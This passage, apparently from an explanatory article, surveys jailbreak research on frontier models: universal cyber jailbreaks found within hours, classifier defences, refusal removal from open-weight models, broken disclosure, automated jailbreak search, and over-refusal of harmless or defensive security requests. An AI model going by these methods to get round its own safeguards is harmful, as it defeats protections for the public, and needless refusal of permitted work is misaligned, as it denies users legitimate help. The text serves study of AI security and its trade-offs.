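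More recent figures are similar. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. Citing OpenAI's own safety report, the security firm Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* states that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before release, some within hours.

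These times don't show that progress has stopped, because they come from different models and subjects, and Davies said that attackers' methods had improved whenever the defences did. A defence that took six hours to break with the tools of 2026 may be stronger than one that took seven hours with those of 2025.

### Are guardrails "security theater"?

Pliny and John V think most of this effort is wasted. In Latent Space's summary, they consider it "security theater" that makes models less capable and does nothing for real safety. They see little point in restricting one company's model when open models are close behind, and they think real safety work happens in the physical world.

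Guardrails seem to work, because some models are much harder to break than others. Barton-Cooper's template worked on nearly every request with some models and on none with others, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found that the cost of a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold. The test of Anthropic's classifiers is stronger evidence, because the prompts stayed the same and their success rate fell from 14% to 0.5%. Models' capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance in the competition data Davies presented, so the large differences probably come from what companies spend on defence.

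Guardrails on a closed model can only deny attackers help that open models can't yet give. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, gave harmful answers to 99% of the requests in Barton-Cooper's template. Newer open models such as Kimi K3 resisted better, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals directly, and Davies reported much less progress there.

Pliny is also right that guardrails reduce capability, though the effect varies by user. A refusal rate of 0.05% is hardly noticeable across all of Anthropic's traffic. But security researchers often need to build a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real, and GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its standard safeguards, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found a smaller trade-off in its tests. Astra refused 83% of the requests it was supposed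 to refuse, up from 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95%.

Approved access reduces the burden on people who are able and willing to verify their identity, but it does little for a pseudonymous hobbyist.

Even a model with good guardrails becomes safer only if someone fixes the weaknesses people report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, evidence of a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Grok models resisted the jailbreak much better in later tests, but the company never confirmed that it had acted on the report.

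### Less for intuition to work on

Pliny's method depends on learning from the model's replies. Refusals vary in wording and firmness, and someone who has read thousands may notice a weak one. But a classifier usually returns the same short message or nothing, so the jailbreaker can't tell whether the persona failed, the spelling was too odd or the subject would have been blocked in any wording.

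Information theory gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and the jailbreaker learns only whether it worked, the average information from one attempt, in bits, is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An attempt with an even chance of success gives 1 bit of information. An attempt with a 1 in 1,000 chance gives about 0.011 bits, so it takes nearly 90 such attempts to learn as much. Practising on a model without classifiers would give more feedback, but mostly about how to prevent refusals, which is a different problem from getting past a classifier.

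Companies give their testers extra information for this reason. Anthropic told participants in its 2025 programme which of their answers had passed. OpenAI showed outside testers which stage of Astra's safeguards had blocked a prompt, and its own red team could also read the model's private reasoning. Four private red-teaming organisations with this kind of access found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new ones, which it patched. One part of that effort used about 200,000 computing hours on high-end chips.

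A program can jailbreak a model with very little feedback if it can make enough attempts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes Davies's team doing this to a model that had refused a dangerous request. Their custom algorithm sent it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it answered.
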